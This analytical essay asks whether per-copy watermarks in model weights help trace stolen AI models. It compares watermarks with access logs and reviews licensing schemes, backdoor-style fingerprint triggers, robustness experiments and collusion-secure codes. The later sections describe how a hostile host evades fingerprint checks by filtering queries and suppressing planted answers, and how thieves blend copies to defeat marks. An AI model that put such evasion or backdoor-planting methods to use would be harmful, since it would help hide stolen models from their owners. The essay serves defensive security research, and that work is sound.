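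Deterrence works better on the companies that look after the copies. Suppose the contract makes a cloud company pay heavily if its copy leaks. In the example of ten copies, seven are with outsiders, and without marks each of them can say the leak probably came from one of the others. Marks make that harder to say for the company whose copy leaked, which gives it a reason to spend more on guards and monitoring. This is Lampson's reasoning applied to a careless company instead of a thief. It may work even when the thief is a foreign state, because the courts can still reach the company. It will work less well if the company couldn't have stopped the attack however much it spent.

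This is an argument about incentives, and Lampson's examples are burglary, shoplifting and ordinary computer crime. It gives developers a reason to tell their partners about the marks, but it isn't evidence that a mark has ever deterred a thief.

### Discovering a theft

A mark can also reveal a theft that nobody noticed. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security interviewees also said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A developer could therefore first learn that its weights had been stolen when someone found a marked copy in use.

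That could be valuable, because an undetected intruder may still have access when the developer finishes its next model. Stoneburner wrote that detecting a breach is of little use without an effective response. In this case the developer can respond effectively by looking for the intruder, changing passwords and keys, and waiting to move new weights onto the affected systems.

The developer often doesn't need a watermark to recognise its own model. If an unreleased model appears on a public website, the developer can download it and compare its weights with the original's. Even if the weights have been altered somewhat, an intrinsic fingerprint may be enough to show where the model came from. A watermark is more useful when the thief runs the model behind an online service, where the developer can only send queries. Even then, using the same mark in every copy would reveal the theft, so this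 is a weak argument for marking each copy differently.

A watermark also does not help with the thefts that are hardest to detect. A state agency that can stay hidden in a network for years can presumably run a stolen model secretly in its own buildings.

### Finding the leak

The best argument for per-copy marks is that they can show a developer where to look. If copy 7 leaked, the developer can investigate the company that had it, suspend deliveries to that company and leave the other sites running. Without a mark or any other clue, the developer might have to inspect all ten sites. If each is equally likely to be the source and the developer inspects them one by one, it will reach the right one on the fifth or sixth inspection on average, and an intruder could be at work throughout.

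This addresses premise 3 directly. The mark reduces the chance of another theft if the developer acts on what it learns. Unlike deterrence, this works even when the thief is beyond the reach of the law.

Access logs may already provide the attribution that a watermark would. RAND expects companies to keep these logs starting at SL1, and to record all sensitive interactions with the weights starting at SL2. If the logs show that a maintenance account at a particular data centre read the entire model and sent three terabytes to an unknown address, the developer doesn't need a watermark to trace the leak.

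Logs can also record the account, time and method of a theft, while a mark that encodes only the copy's number identifies only the copy. A developer who knows that a cloud company lost the model still doesn't know whether the cause was a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a bug, so the engineers who have to close the route will need the company's logs anyway. Logs may also be useful while the theft is still in progress, or when the stolen copy never surfaces.

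So the case for marks depends on what happens when the logs fail, and there are several ways they can.

**Altered or missing logs.** Stoneburner warns that an intruder who obtains the password of an all-powerful administrator account can easily bypass accountability mechanisms. RAND doesn't ask for hardware protection of logs until SL4, so at lower levels a skilled intruder might get past software protections and delete the relevant entries. Breaking into the logging system doesn't change a watermark in the stolen copy. The intruder would have to find the mark and remove it from the weights, and experiments are needed to show whether that is difficult.

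According to course material from Tampere University in Finland, a log may protect its stored entries and still contain information that somebody manipulated before it was recorded. If a thief signs in with an engineer's stolen password, the log will record that the engineer opened the file. A watermark won't reveal the thief's name either, but it can confirm that the leaked copy came from the site where the engineer works. That would make it more likely that the suspicious entry was related to the theft.

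In one of the five settings RAND considers, a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. The developer then depends on that organisation to keep good logs and to share them honestly after an embarrassing failure. If the model leaked from one of seven such partners, they might all report that nothing unusual had happened, but a different watermark in each partner's copy would show which report was wrong.

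**Stray copies.** RAND's list of attacks includes stealing an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data. A technician at the cloud company might copy the model onto a test server for convenience and forget about it. If a thief then steals that copy, the main system's logs may contain nothing unusual. The stolen copy still carries the mark, the number 7, because copying the weights also copies the mark.

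The table below assumes that the mark is still readable and that the developer can test the stolen copy.

| Situation | What the logs may show | What a per-copy mark adds |
|---|---|---|
| One site with complete logs | Account, time, method and amount of data | Almost nothing |
| One site where the intruder deleted the logs | Little | Almost nothing, because there is only one possible source |
| Several sites, each with complete logs that it shares | The site and the method | Confirmation |
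| Several sites with poor, altered or withheld logs | Several suspects, or none | The site |
| A forgotten duplicate | Possibly nothing | The copy from which someone made the duplicate |
| Many staff with access at one site | The account, if the logs are accurate | The site, but not the person |

Bad logs alone don't make a per-copy mark useful (second row), because there must also be several plausible sources. At a single site, a mark would help more if it distinguished individual servers or the dates of copies, as Brown and colleagues propose.

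Marks also depend on records, so they share some of the weaknesses of logs. If the developer finds the number 7 in a leaked copy, it needs a register that shows who received copy 7. An intruder who could alter that register could shift the blame to another company. But a register of ten copies has ten lines and rarely changes, so the developer can print it and put it in a safe. It can't do that with millions of log entries that arrive continuously from many machines.

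Within the developer's own systems, money is probably better spent on improving the logs than on watermarks, because better logs can also help to stop a theft in progress. The case for logs is weaker for copies on other companies' systems. The developer can demand good logs in its contracts but can't be sure of getting them, whereas it can mark a copy without anyone's cooperation before handing it over.

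### Holding someone responsible

Some people think it matters who was responsible for a theft, even if knowing doesn't make future thefts less likely. Lampson lists accountability as one of four basic needs in information security, alongside secrecy, integrity and availability. He describes it as knowing who has had access to information or resources. If a company's carelessness let criminals get a dangerous model, the public might reasonably want to know which company it was. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems, which strengthens the case for holding them accountable.

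A mark only partly fits the official definitions of accountability. Stoneburner's version is about tracing actions "to the individual level", but a mark can't trace the theft of weights to anyone. It traces the weights to the organisation that was responsible for protecting them.

NIST's glossary has another definition of accountability that fits much better. Taken from a US communications security manual, it says that a person entrusted with equipment, secret keys or information must answer "for the loss or misuse" of it. A soldier who signs for a code book is accountable for it, whoever steals it, and a cloud company that signs for copy 7 could be in the same position. So a watermark can help hold a custodian accountable for a copy, even though it can't establish who is responsible for the theft.

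But a watermark may not be strong enough evidence to settle a dispute. According to the Tampere material, establishing legal responsibility may require better evidence than a technical investigation does. The developer wrote the number 7 into the cloud company's copy of the weights and may have kept an identical copy. If a leaked model contains that number, the cloud company can argue that the developer lost the duplicate, or even leaked it to shift the blame. The developer can use a mark that only it can create and read to decide where to start looking, but an outsider has to trust the developer's account of that mark.

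The developer itself may be the source of a leak. If it reads the mark and finds the number of a copy from its own data centre, it has a strong incentive not to disclose the result. For the developer to be accountable to the public, someone else would need to hold the key, or at least be present when the developer reads the mark.

The official sources also probably do not treat accountability purely as an end in itself. Stoneburner lists it as an objective but explains its importance by what it supports, such as deterrence and finding faults, which are the benefits that supporters of watermarks already claim. Accountability has the clearest independent value where a law or contract makes someone liable for losing a copy, and there the purpose may be compensation or justice as much as security.

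### Being a control and deserving a place in a tier

Per-copy marks pass the risk-based test for a control when a developer has several copies in different hands and is prepared to act on the result. Under those conditions they also pass NIST's narrower test, because finding a leak can help keep other information confidential. A mark that nobody would check passes neither test. Standards don't require every measure that qualifies as a control.

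NIST counts some measures as security controls without expecting every system to have them. According to Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue*, incident handling is in all three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Identity proofing, which means checking that people are who they claim to be before giving them an account, is only in the moderate and high baselines. Adaptive authentication, which asks for extra proof of identity in suspicious circumstances, is in none. NIST's control for tainted data, which could cover a hidden mark in weights, is also optional.

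ISO's catalogue advises organisations to weigh the resources a control would take against its value to the business and the damage that incidents might do without it. A mark adds value only if the stolen copy surfaces, the mark is readable, and the developer doesn't already know the source from its logs. If half of stolen copies surfaced, the mark were readable in half of those, and the developer couldn't identify the source from its logs in 40% of the remaining cases, the mark would help in one theft out of ten. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the benefit shrinks and how much it depends on the quality of the logs.

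One in ten might still be worthwhile, since a mark costs little compared with guarding a data centre. But requiring one gives a security team another thing to configure, document and get wrong. Lampson blames much of the poor state of computer security on how complicated it is to set up, and recommends drastic simplification. A team that hasn't yet secured its logs or counted its copies should do those things first.

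Marks are also hard to place in levels based on the strength of the attacker. Stronger attackers are better at altering logs, which makes a mark more useful, but they are also more likely to keep a stolen model to themselves and to be out of reach of the courts, which makes it less useful. The number of organisations holding copies may matter more than either effect. A developer at SL3 with seven outside partners could have a better reason to mark its weights than one at SL5 that keeps every copy on its own premises.

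## What marking schemes were designed for: licensing and ownership

Most researchers who have designed marks for model weights wanted to help companies enforce licences and prove ownership. They usually assume that the culprit offers the model to the public for money, which fits the view that marking is a commercial tool. But some of their schemes give each customer's copy its own mark, which could also help trace weights that a spy steals from a customer's computers.

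### How researchers describe the purpose

Xu and colleagues survey copyright protection and classify it as digital rights management, the branch of computing concerned with controlling how people use copyrighted material. They separate intrinsic fingerprints from "invasive" methods, which change the model. Some invasive methods write a signal into the weights. Others use backdoors, a technique borrowed from attackers, and train the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt.

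The survey says a good mark must be harmless, secret and durable. The owner must also be able to read it reliably, and it must not match unrelated models. None of these five requirements is that the mark distinguish one copy from another, though after a leak a security team would most want to know which copy got out. Some of the surveyed methods can distinguish copies, including one that encodes a user's identity by rearranging parts of the model.

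Xu and colleagues also devote a section to passing a mark on from a base model to the many specialised versions a company makes from it. This matters to a company with a product line, but much less to one guarding a single unreleased model.

They count leaks through cyberattacks as a security concern, but the harm they describe is someone redistributing the model or making money from it without the developer's consent. Their requirements are the same whether the person holding the model broke in to get it or ignored a licence.

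### A licence enforced with secret questions

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a way for developers to hand out model weights and still get paid whenever somebody uses them. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Their practical version, OML 1.0, involves the model's owner, a company that hosts the model for the public, a platform that keeps the accounts, and "provers" who test the host's service. It works like this:

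1. The owner uploads the model to the platform, and the host signs a licence.
2. The host receives a copy that the platform or owner has trained to give particular answers to a set of secret questions.
3. Whenever a customer sends a query, the host must pass it to the platform, which records it for billing and returns a signed permission.
4. A prover poses as a customer, asks the host one of the secret questions and reports the answer to the platform.
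5. The platform checks whether it gave permission for that question. If it did, the host has followed the rules. If it didn't, and the answer matches the planted one, the host has used the model without reporting it.
6. The host forfeits a deposit or pays another penalty set out in the licence.

A prover needs only the access that any customer has, so nobody needs to see the host's copy of the weights. The scheme also offers some protection against false accusations. An honest host can point to its permissions. If the provers might be dishonest, the platform gives them the questions but not the answers, so a prover who never contacted the host would have to guess the right answer.

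Each question works only once, because the host sees it and can then block it, so the owner needs many. If a host fails to report a fraction *α* of its queries, and provers ask *n* secret questions, its chance of escaping detection is (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A host that hides one query in a hundred has a 37% chance of escaping after 100 questions, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance after 1,024. These figures assume that all the planted answers still work. Cheng and colleagues found that they could plant about 1,000 answers in a model with seven billion weights while keeping its performance close to the original's.

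Two hosts could also collude by putting every question to both of their copies and refusing to answer whenever the replies differ. If each copy had its own secret questions, the hosts would never give a planted answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the copies into three groups and plant three questions, each left out of a different group. Two hosts can belong to at most two of the groups, so at least one question gets the same planted answer from both copies. When the hosts give that answer, the owner can rule out the group that doesn't have it. By planting questions for many different groupings in advance, the owner can eventually narrow the list to the two culprits. Larger conspiracies require more groups and many more questions.

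This is a sophisticated way of tracing copies, but the basic design addresses only hosts who obtained the model legitimately. An intruder who stole a host's copy would not have signed a licence or paid a deposit. The planted answers would still be in the stolen weights, but they could expose the intruder only if the intruder offered the model as a public service.

Cheng and colleagues rate the security of marking as "medium low", below that of special hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of a processor. They rate cryptography higher still, but a model can run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower on encrypted data. Marks are attractive because they add little overhead and are available now, and a host with a deposit at stake has a financial reason to comply.

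### Theft followed by a lawsuit

Some designs do assume that the weights are stolen. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a thief gets them through an internal leak or a security breach, but it models what happens next on intellectual property lawsuits. The thief sells access to the model through a public service, the owner complains, and a judge has to decide whose model it is.

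In one scheme, a neutral registration authority creates a secret key and uses it to build an encoder that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to unscramble the encoder's output. In a dispute, the judge takes a text the authority has kept, scrambles it, and sends it to the suspect service. If the reply is similar enough to the original text, the judge concludes that the model is stolen.

The neutral authority helps because outsiders would otherwise have to trust the developer's reading of a private mark. Xiong and colleagues also plan for repeated lawsuits by having the judge use a different text each time. Otherwise, a thief who saw the evidence in one case could share it with others, who could train their own stolen copies to forget it. But the key belongs to the model's owner and not to a particular copy, so the test can show whose model the thief is selling but not which data centre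 or customer lost it.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a more recent scheme that does identify the customer. It marks models that send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. The owner slightly changes the weights so that a secret phrase causes the model to choose particular experts. That choice encodes one digit of the customer's number, and other phrases reveal the other digits.

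The owner can mark each customer's copy without training a new model for each one. For an eight-digit number in which each digit has six possible values, the owner trains 48 sets of changes once and then adds the right eight to each copy. That allows almost 1.7 million different numbers, though the owner has to leave many of those numbers unused if the code must also identify customers who combine their copies.

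Liu and colleagues assume that the culprit wants to save or make money, and may have acquired the model under a licence or by illicit means, such as exploiting a weakness in a supplier. They also assume that the culprit cannot afford to train an equivalent model, or to train a substitute on a very large number of the stolen model's answers. They reason that a theft that cost as much as honest development would make no economic sense. The owner can test a suspect service by sending it queries, but Liu and colleagues prefer to inspect the weights, which the owner might get through a court order or by buying a copy on the grey market.

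### Licence-breakers and spies

These assumptions are reasonable for a commercial dispute, but most of them fail for a spy.

| | Licence enforcement | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| How the holder got the model | Usually under a licence, sometimes by theft | By breaking in or recruiting an insider |
| What the holder does with it | Sells access or passes copies on | Uses it in private |
| What removing the mark is worth | Less than the cost of an equivalent model | Possibly much more, if secrecy matters |
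| How the owner can test it | As a customer, or through a court order | Only if a copy surfaces |
| Who decides the case | A court or a licensing platform | Possibly nobody with power over the holder |
| What the owner can gain | Damages, a forfeited deposit or an end to the misuse | Knowledge of where the leak was |

How strong a mark has to be depends on how much a thief would spend to remove it. A company has no reason to spend $100 million removing the mark from a stolen model if it could train its own for the same price. A state might pay more because it lacks the chips or know-how to train one, or because it wants to study the weaknesses of a rival's exact model. A mark strong enough for a lawsuit may therefore be too weak for a security standard.

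But a spy who uses the model only in private doesn't need to remove the mark. Stronger marks would therefore help only against thieves who release or sell a model and want to hide its origin.

Some security threats don't resemble espionage, though. A criminal group that sells access to a stolen model behaves much like a dishonest licensee, except that it is harder to sue. An employee who releases the weights publicly makes no money, so the owner may have no profits to claim, but can inspect the weights without a court order. In both cases, a mark designed for licensing could still show where the copy came from because the copy has surfaced, which matters more than whether the thief's motive is commercial.

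### Customers' computers are also targets

Licensing and security often involve the same copies of a model, but the argument that marks are only for commercial disputes also assumes that they involve different ones. RAND includes models that other organisations run on their own premises among the settings that need protection. Liu and colleagues also consider such copies, and note that efficient designs now let companies run very capable models on their own servers without their data leaving the building.

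Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that developers of closed models should offer this arrangement because it protects customers' privacy, but that it must also prevent theft of the model. Developers who do this will have more copies on computers they don't control, and more reason to want to trace a leak to a particular copy.

Researchers recognised the value of per-copy marks years ago. Such a mark identifies the customer who received the copy, who may be the victim of a theft rather than the thief. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) therefore goes too far in describing per-copy marks as a way to learn who stole a model.

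A licensing scheme and a security programme could therefore use the same mark but should act on it differently. Finding customer 7's mark in an unauthorised service is evidence for a licensing platform that customer 7 broke the contract, whereas a security team should ask customer 7 for its access logs and check whether an intruder is still there. Treating the customer as a suspect from the start could make it less willing to help. A security standard based on a commercial scheme would need its own rules for responding to a match.

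Commercial schemes also leave some copies unmarked. Liu and colleagues mark each copy before it goes to a customer, and they assume that the owner keeps the original, unmarked weights secret. Their mark would not help trace an original stolen from the developer's own servers, which is the kind of theft that frontier security standards are chiefly meant to prevent. A thief who had both the original and a customer's copy could also subtract one from the other to see what the owner had added.

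The developer could fix this by marking its internal copies too. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that would suit them because it requires no training and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. It works because different sets of weights can perform the same calculation. For example, the owner can double the numbers coming out of one step and halve them at the next, or change the order of some internal components. Its stated purpose is to give different clients different weights for the same model, so that the owner can detect leaks or unauthorised use, but it would work equally well for copies in a developer's own data centres.

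This weakens the argument that commercial incentives make a marking rule unnecessary. A developer that sells licensed copies has a business reason to mark them. It has much less reason to mark the copies it keeps or lends to outside testers, since no licence fees depend on them. Without a rule, those copies are the most likely to go unmarked, so any standard that requires marks should cover them.

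### Studying misuse of open models

Marks may also be useful for safety when nobody has stolen the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. People have already modified open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material and altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

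Casper and colleagues want provenance tools that can show, for example, which model a modified version came from and how people have changed it. The tools they consider include watermarks and statistical tests for whether two models are related. Better information about misuse could help developers and governments judge the risks of future releases. The same tools could help enforce licences, but they consider that a secondary benefit.

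Research on tracing harmful versions of openly released models is good evidence that marking isn't purely commercial, but much weaker evidence that a standard for protecting weights should include marks. The weights of these models are no longer secret, and anyone may download the same file. Researchers need to identify only which model a harmful version came from, so an intrinsic fingerprint may be enough.

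### Which developers mark their copies

There is little public evidence that developers mark their weights. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked at several image and video generators. None of the reports mentioned provenance methods as a safety measure. Casper and colleagues caution that the developers may have used such methods without reporting them, and suggest that the methods may also be too immature.

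That review covers only open models, for which separate marks matter least. Developers also give copies to customers, cloud companies and testers. In one public example, a model leaked in 2024 from an early customer of the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive described it as watermarked. That doesn't establish that each customer had a different mark.

Developers have some reason not to discuss marking publicly, because a detailed description of a mark would help a thief find it. They could still tell partners in private contracts that each copy is marked, without explaining how the mark works. Public silence is therefore only weak evidence that marking is rare, but it leaves anyone writing a standard with little established practice to copy.

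## What experiments show about marks in stolen weights

Researchers have shown many times that a mark can survive ordinary changes to a model, such as a little further training. They know much less about whether a mark survives a thief who expects it and tries to defeat it. When the owner can only send queries to a suspect model, such a thief usually succeeds. Detection looks more promising when the owner has the stolen file itself, but the most relevant study did not test the mark against a thief who tried to remove it.

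### A watermark tested as a defence against theft

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark as a defence against weight theft and call it "both effective and cheap". Their main finding is that thieves could compress stolen weights much further than people had assumed, and so get them out sooner and with less risk of detection. In response, they tried three defences and considered the watermark the most promising. Training a model to resist compression helped only modestly. Repeatedly transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged failed on its own because an attacker could undo the transformations, so marks that consist of such a transformation may also be removable.

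Embedding it takes six steps:

1. The owner writes a 128-bit message that gives the time and origin of the copy.
2. The owner pads the message with zeros to 447 bits. An error-correcting code called BCH(511,447) then adds 64 check bits, which make it possible to repair some misread bits later. More zeros bring the total to 640 bits.
3. The owner secretly picks *R* weights from one layer of the model.
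4. Each of the 640 bits gets its own secret pattern of plus and minus ones, with one entry for each chosen weight. The owner changes weight *r* by Δ*w<sub>r</sub>* = *γ* Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *b<sub>k</sub>* *S<sub>kr</sub>*. Here *b<sub>k</sub>* is +1 or −1, depending on bit *k*, and *S<sub>kr</sub>* is the entry for weight *r* in that bit's pattern. Every chosen weight therefore carries a little of every bit.
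5. The owner sets the strength of the mark at *γ* = 6*σ*/√*R*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how widely they vary.
6. The owner calculates the direction in which training on ordinary text would push the chosen weights, and removes the part of the mark that lies along it. Later fine-tuning should then disturb the mark less.

To read bit *k*, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its entry in that bit's pattern and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. The error-correcting code then corrects as many misread bits as it can.

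The choice of *γ* makes such small changes readable. In the total for one bit, the model's ordinary weights mostly cancel out because the pattern gives them random signs, leaving noise of about *σ*√*R*. The mark's contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to *γR* = 6*σ*√*R*, which is six times the noise for any *R*. If the ordinary weights behave like random numbers, the owner should misread only about one bit in a billion before any fine-tuning.

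Choosing more weights lets the owner change each one less. With a million chosen weights, a typical one would change by about 15% of *σ*.

Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, once the weights and data were in memory. Even for a model with many more layers, the computation would be trivial compared with training. A developer would spend more effort guarding the keys and keeping the register of copies.

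To test the mark, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 900,000 words. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, over a hundredfold range. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message.

### How far the result goes

The 3% figure seems inconsistent with the code. A standard BCH code of this length needs nine check bits for each error it is guaranteed to correct, so the 64 check bits cover seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4%. At a 3% error rate, the owner would misread about 15 bits. If those errors were random, the code would recover the message less than 2% of the time.

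Since Brown and colleagues recovered the message, the true error rate in their runs was probably well below 3%. They also found that the signal-to-noise ratio barely changed during fine-tuning, which also suggests a low error rate.

A decoder could also do better than the standard one by using the fact that 319 of the 447 message bits are padding, which the owner knows to be zero. If it set those bits to zero first, only 192 uncertain bits would remain, and the seven errors the code can correct would be 3.6% of them. Even then, at an error rate of 3%, the owner would fail to recover the message about one time in four. The description of the decoder doesn't include this step. Anyone considering the scheme would need the exact error counts, because "below 3%" could mean a comfortable margin or almost certain failure.

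Brown and colleagues also tested only one layer of a small model, assuming that other layers would behave similarly. They acknowledge that they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

They also report no test of the mark after compression. This gap is more surprising, because in the theft they warn about, the thief takes a compressed copy, and the mark is readable only if it survives. Compression could erase the mark, since it discards fine detail in the weights and the mark is fine detail. But each bit is spread across many weights, so the owner can lose much of the signal in any one weight and still read the total. An experiment could show which effect is larger, and it would take little work for researchers who already have both the mark and the compressed models.

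The evidence so far supports calling the mark "effective" only in a narrow case. It should identify a copy that a thief takes at full size, fine-tunes a little and releases without trying to hide where it came from. That covers some real threats, such as a careless employee or an activist who posts the file unchanged, but not the patient intruder in the paper.

### Other marks after ordinary fine-tuning

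Several groups have marked a model, fine-tuned it on public datasets of example conversations, and checked whether the mark still worked. Unlike the scheme above, theirs are mostly for owners who can only query the suspect model, not inspect its weights.

*EverTracer* uses 100 ordinary news texts as its planted data, and Xiong and colleagues use scrambled texts that the model learns to restore. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between two messages. For example, if a user says they don't like drinking water and then says they drank three bottles today, the model gives a planted reply. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train the model on more than 300 invented narratives about two families, then give it the first half of a narrative and compare its continuation with the original.

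| Scheme | What the percentage measures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EverTracer* | Planted texts that the model seems to have memorised | 97–100% | 15–98% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Scrambled texts that the model restores | 100% | 100% |
| *CTCC* | Contradictions that produce the planted reply | 100% | 41–100% |
| KinGuard, by Xu and colleagues | How well the test tells planted narratives from other texts (50% is guessing) | 100% | 62–100% |

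A score in this table is stronger evidence the further it is above an unmarked model's score. In CTCC's worst case, only 41% of the contradictions still produced the planted reply. But unmarked models never gave that reply in testing, so an owner who tried ten contradictions would have a 99.5% chance of getting it at least once, if each try were independent. KinGuard's worst score of 62% is higher but much weaker evidence, because an unmarked model scored 55%.

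EverTracer's worst result, 15%, lies in between. The test can wrongly count up to 5% of texts a model has never seen as memorised, so 15% is three times what an unrelated model would produce, which is suspicious but hardly proof.

Results also varied in ways that a developer could not have predicted, because the developer has to choose the mark before knowing how a thief will fine-tune the model. After Llama 3 was fine-tuned on one collection of 52,000 examples, EverTracer detected 96% of the planted texts when they came from one news collection, but only 19% when they came from another. With CTCC, Llama 2 kept 97% of its planted behaviour after one fine-tuning run and 41% after a different one.

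Ordinary changes other than fine-tuning also matter. Many people who run models round off the weights to save memory. CTCC's mark still worked every time on Llama 2 and Mistral after rounding from 16 bits per weight to 4, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks also survived rounding. This is mildly encouraging for marks generally, although such rounding is much gentler than the compression that Brown and colleagues fear. Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, did more damage. It left EverTracer with 13 to 72% of its signal on Llama 2, and CTCC with 65 to 100%.

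Some marks also make the model worse. Xiong and colleagues' mark survived everything they tried, but it cut Mistral's average score on a set of language tests from 64% to 55%. Three other models lost only one to three points. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a small lead over its competitors would not accept a nine-point drop for a mark.

None of the four schemes in the table identifies which copy leaked. Liu and colleagues designed a scheme that does, by giving each customer a different number. In tests on five models of a kind that many leading developers now use, they report identifying the right customer up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from the model's outputs. These may be the most useful figures here for a security team, although they too come from the scheme's designers.

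The evidence is also limited because the fine-tuning was light, with at most 52,000 examples, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. EverTracer, CTCC and KinGuard also come from overlapping groups of researchers at Zhejiang University, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

Different groups can also get opposite results for the same mark. Xiong and colleagues tested an older scheme called Instructional Fingerprinting, in which an odd prompt produces a set reply. They found that it still worked 100% of the time after they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the collection of 52,000 examples. The EverTracer and CTCC papers report 0% for the same scheme, model and collection. Differences in how each group inserted the mark or ran the training presumably explain this, so a published success rate is weak evidence of a mark's durability unless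 it comes from a standard test.

### A host who expects to be tested

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the holder of a marked model actively tries to keep it from being recognized. They imagined a host who has the weights and sells access to the model. The host knows how the marking scheme works but not the owner's secret questions, has no other model of the same quality, and must keep giving customers useful answers. The owner can only send queries to the hosted model.

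The experiments tested attacks on ten published schemes, using Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The host evaded all of the owner's questions under eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% under the other two. The model usually lost less than 10% of its performance, and often less than 5%.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the source of one of the eight schemes, reports planting 24,576 secret questions and answers in a model without much harm to its performance. In a separate test with 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. This is an excellent mark by the usual standards, yet the host in Nasery and colleagues' experiments suppressed every planted answer while losing less than 5% of performance. Survival under fine-tuning is evidently weak evidence that a mark will survive a hostile host.

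Nasery and colleagues had no obvious reason to want marks to fail, since four of the five had worked on OML, the licensing scheme that uses secret questions of this kind to catch dishonest hosts.

The evasion rates depend on where the owner looks for the planted answer. When the owner searched the whole reply instead of only the start, the host's success rate fell to about 95% against one of the eight schemes and about 90% against another. Evading most questions may also not be enough, because a single planted answer could justify a closer look. If the questions are independent, a host who evades each of 16 questions 94% of the time still has a 63% chance of giving at least one planted answer.

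The host in these experiments defeats the test by interfering with the service's inputs or outputs. This doesn't work once the owner has a copy of the weights, because the owner can run the model without the host's software. The experiments show that a thief who sells access can probably hide a mark of this type, but not that a thief who publishes the weights can. They also don't cover marks like Brown and colleagues', which the owner reads without querying the model.

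They also don't cover the newer schemes in the table above. Xiong and colleagues designed theirs with a hostile host in mind, and in their own tests it kept working both when they altered the model's replies and when they trained the model to forget a question that had leaked from an earlier court case. But the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' tests. The EverTracer and CTCC researchers both acknowledge that they have not tested their marks against a published technique for erasing marks.

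A thief's chance of evading a mark can also depend on which of the owner's secrets the thief knows. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested its scheme against three opponents. One who knew the owner's secret prompts and the words the owner would look for in the replies could evade detection completely. One who knew the method in detail but not those words did much worse. One who knew only the general idea hardly ever succeeded.

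The developer therefore has to protect the mark's secret key as well as the weights. An intruder who stays in a network for years may find both. Keeping the key on a separate system, ideally with a separate organisation, would help. It also helps if the owner can read the mark in a downloaded file, because that reveals nothing to the thief.

### Thieves who compare copies

A thief who gets several differently marked copies of a model can try to mix them into one whose mark matches none of the originals. Ordinary error-correcting codes, such as the one Brown and colleagues use, are designed to repair random damage, not deliberate mixing.

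Codes that can cope with mixing are called collusion-secure, and the best-known kind is named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos. For each position in the code, the owner secretly picks a probability, then gives each copy a 1 at that position with that probability and a 0 otherwise. To trace a leak, the owner scores each copy by comparing it with the leaked one. If the probability at a position is 5%, only a few copies have a 1 there, so when the leaked copy also has a 1, those few gain many points. A copy gains few points for matching the leaked copy where almost all copies have the same symbol, and it loses points for differing. Over a long code, the points roughly cancel out for a copy the thief didn't use, but they build up for the copies the thief mixed, because the thief had only their symbols to work with.

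Tracing thieves who combine their copies requires a longer code. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for jointly trained models that monitor interference with satellite navigation, gives the required length as *O*(*c*<sup>2</sup> log(*N*/*ε*)), where *c* is the number of copies the thieves combine, *N* is the number of copies in existence, and *ε* is the owner's accepted risk of accusing an innocent holder.

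The code that marks each copy must be about four times as long to identify a thief who combines four copies instead of two. Increasing the number of copies in existence from 10 to 10,000 makes the code only 1.75 times as long, if the owner accepts a 0.1% chance of a false accusation. A developer should therefore worry more about how many copies one thief could get than about how many it hands out.

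A mark in the weights can be long, because a large model has billions of numbers in which to hide it. Length is a bigger problem for marks that rely on secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting* proves that the owner can identify at least one of *K* colluding hosts with high probability, but the proof allows for a number of questions that grows with 2<sup>*K*</sup>*K*<sup>*K*+1</sup>. Going from two colluders to four multiplies that figure by 512.

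This is a worst-case guarantee, and the designers needed far fewer questions in simulations. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, a pool of about 2,000 questions, with roughly 500 in each copy, was nearly always enough. The designers also argue that large groups are unlikely, because hosts who compare answers have to run every copy for every query, which multiplies their costs. That reasoning applies to dishonest licensees but not to a thief who blends the weights of several copies into a single model and so has only one model to run. Liu and colleagues report that their marks, which use Tardos-style codes, resist such blending as long as the number of copies stays within a limit the owner sets when designing the code.

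Many marking schemes lack this protection. ZK-Trace notes that FedTracker, for example, doesn't use a collusion-secure code. It also criticises an earlier scheme that does use one, because that scheme assumes the owner can read the code without error. This assumption is optimistic when a thief may have altered the model.

Even a good code is guaranteed to identify only one of the copies a thief combined. That may be enough for a court, but a security team needs to find every site that leaked. If the thief combined copies 3 and 7, two sites have leaked, and if the developer finds and repairs only one, its next model could be stolen from the other.

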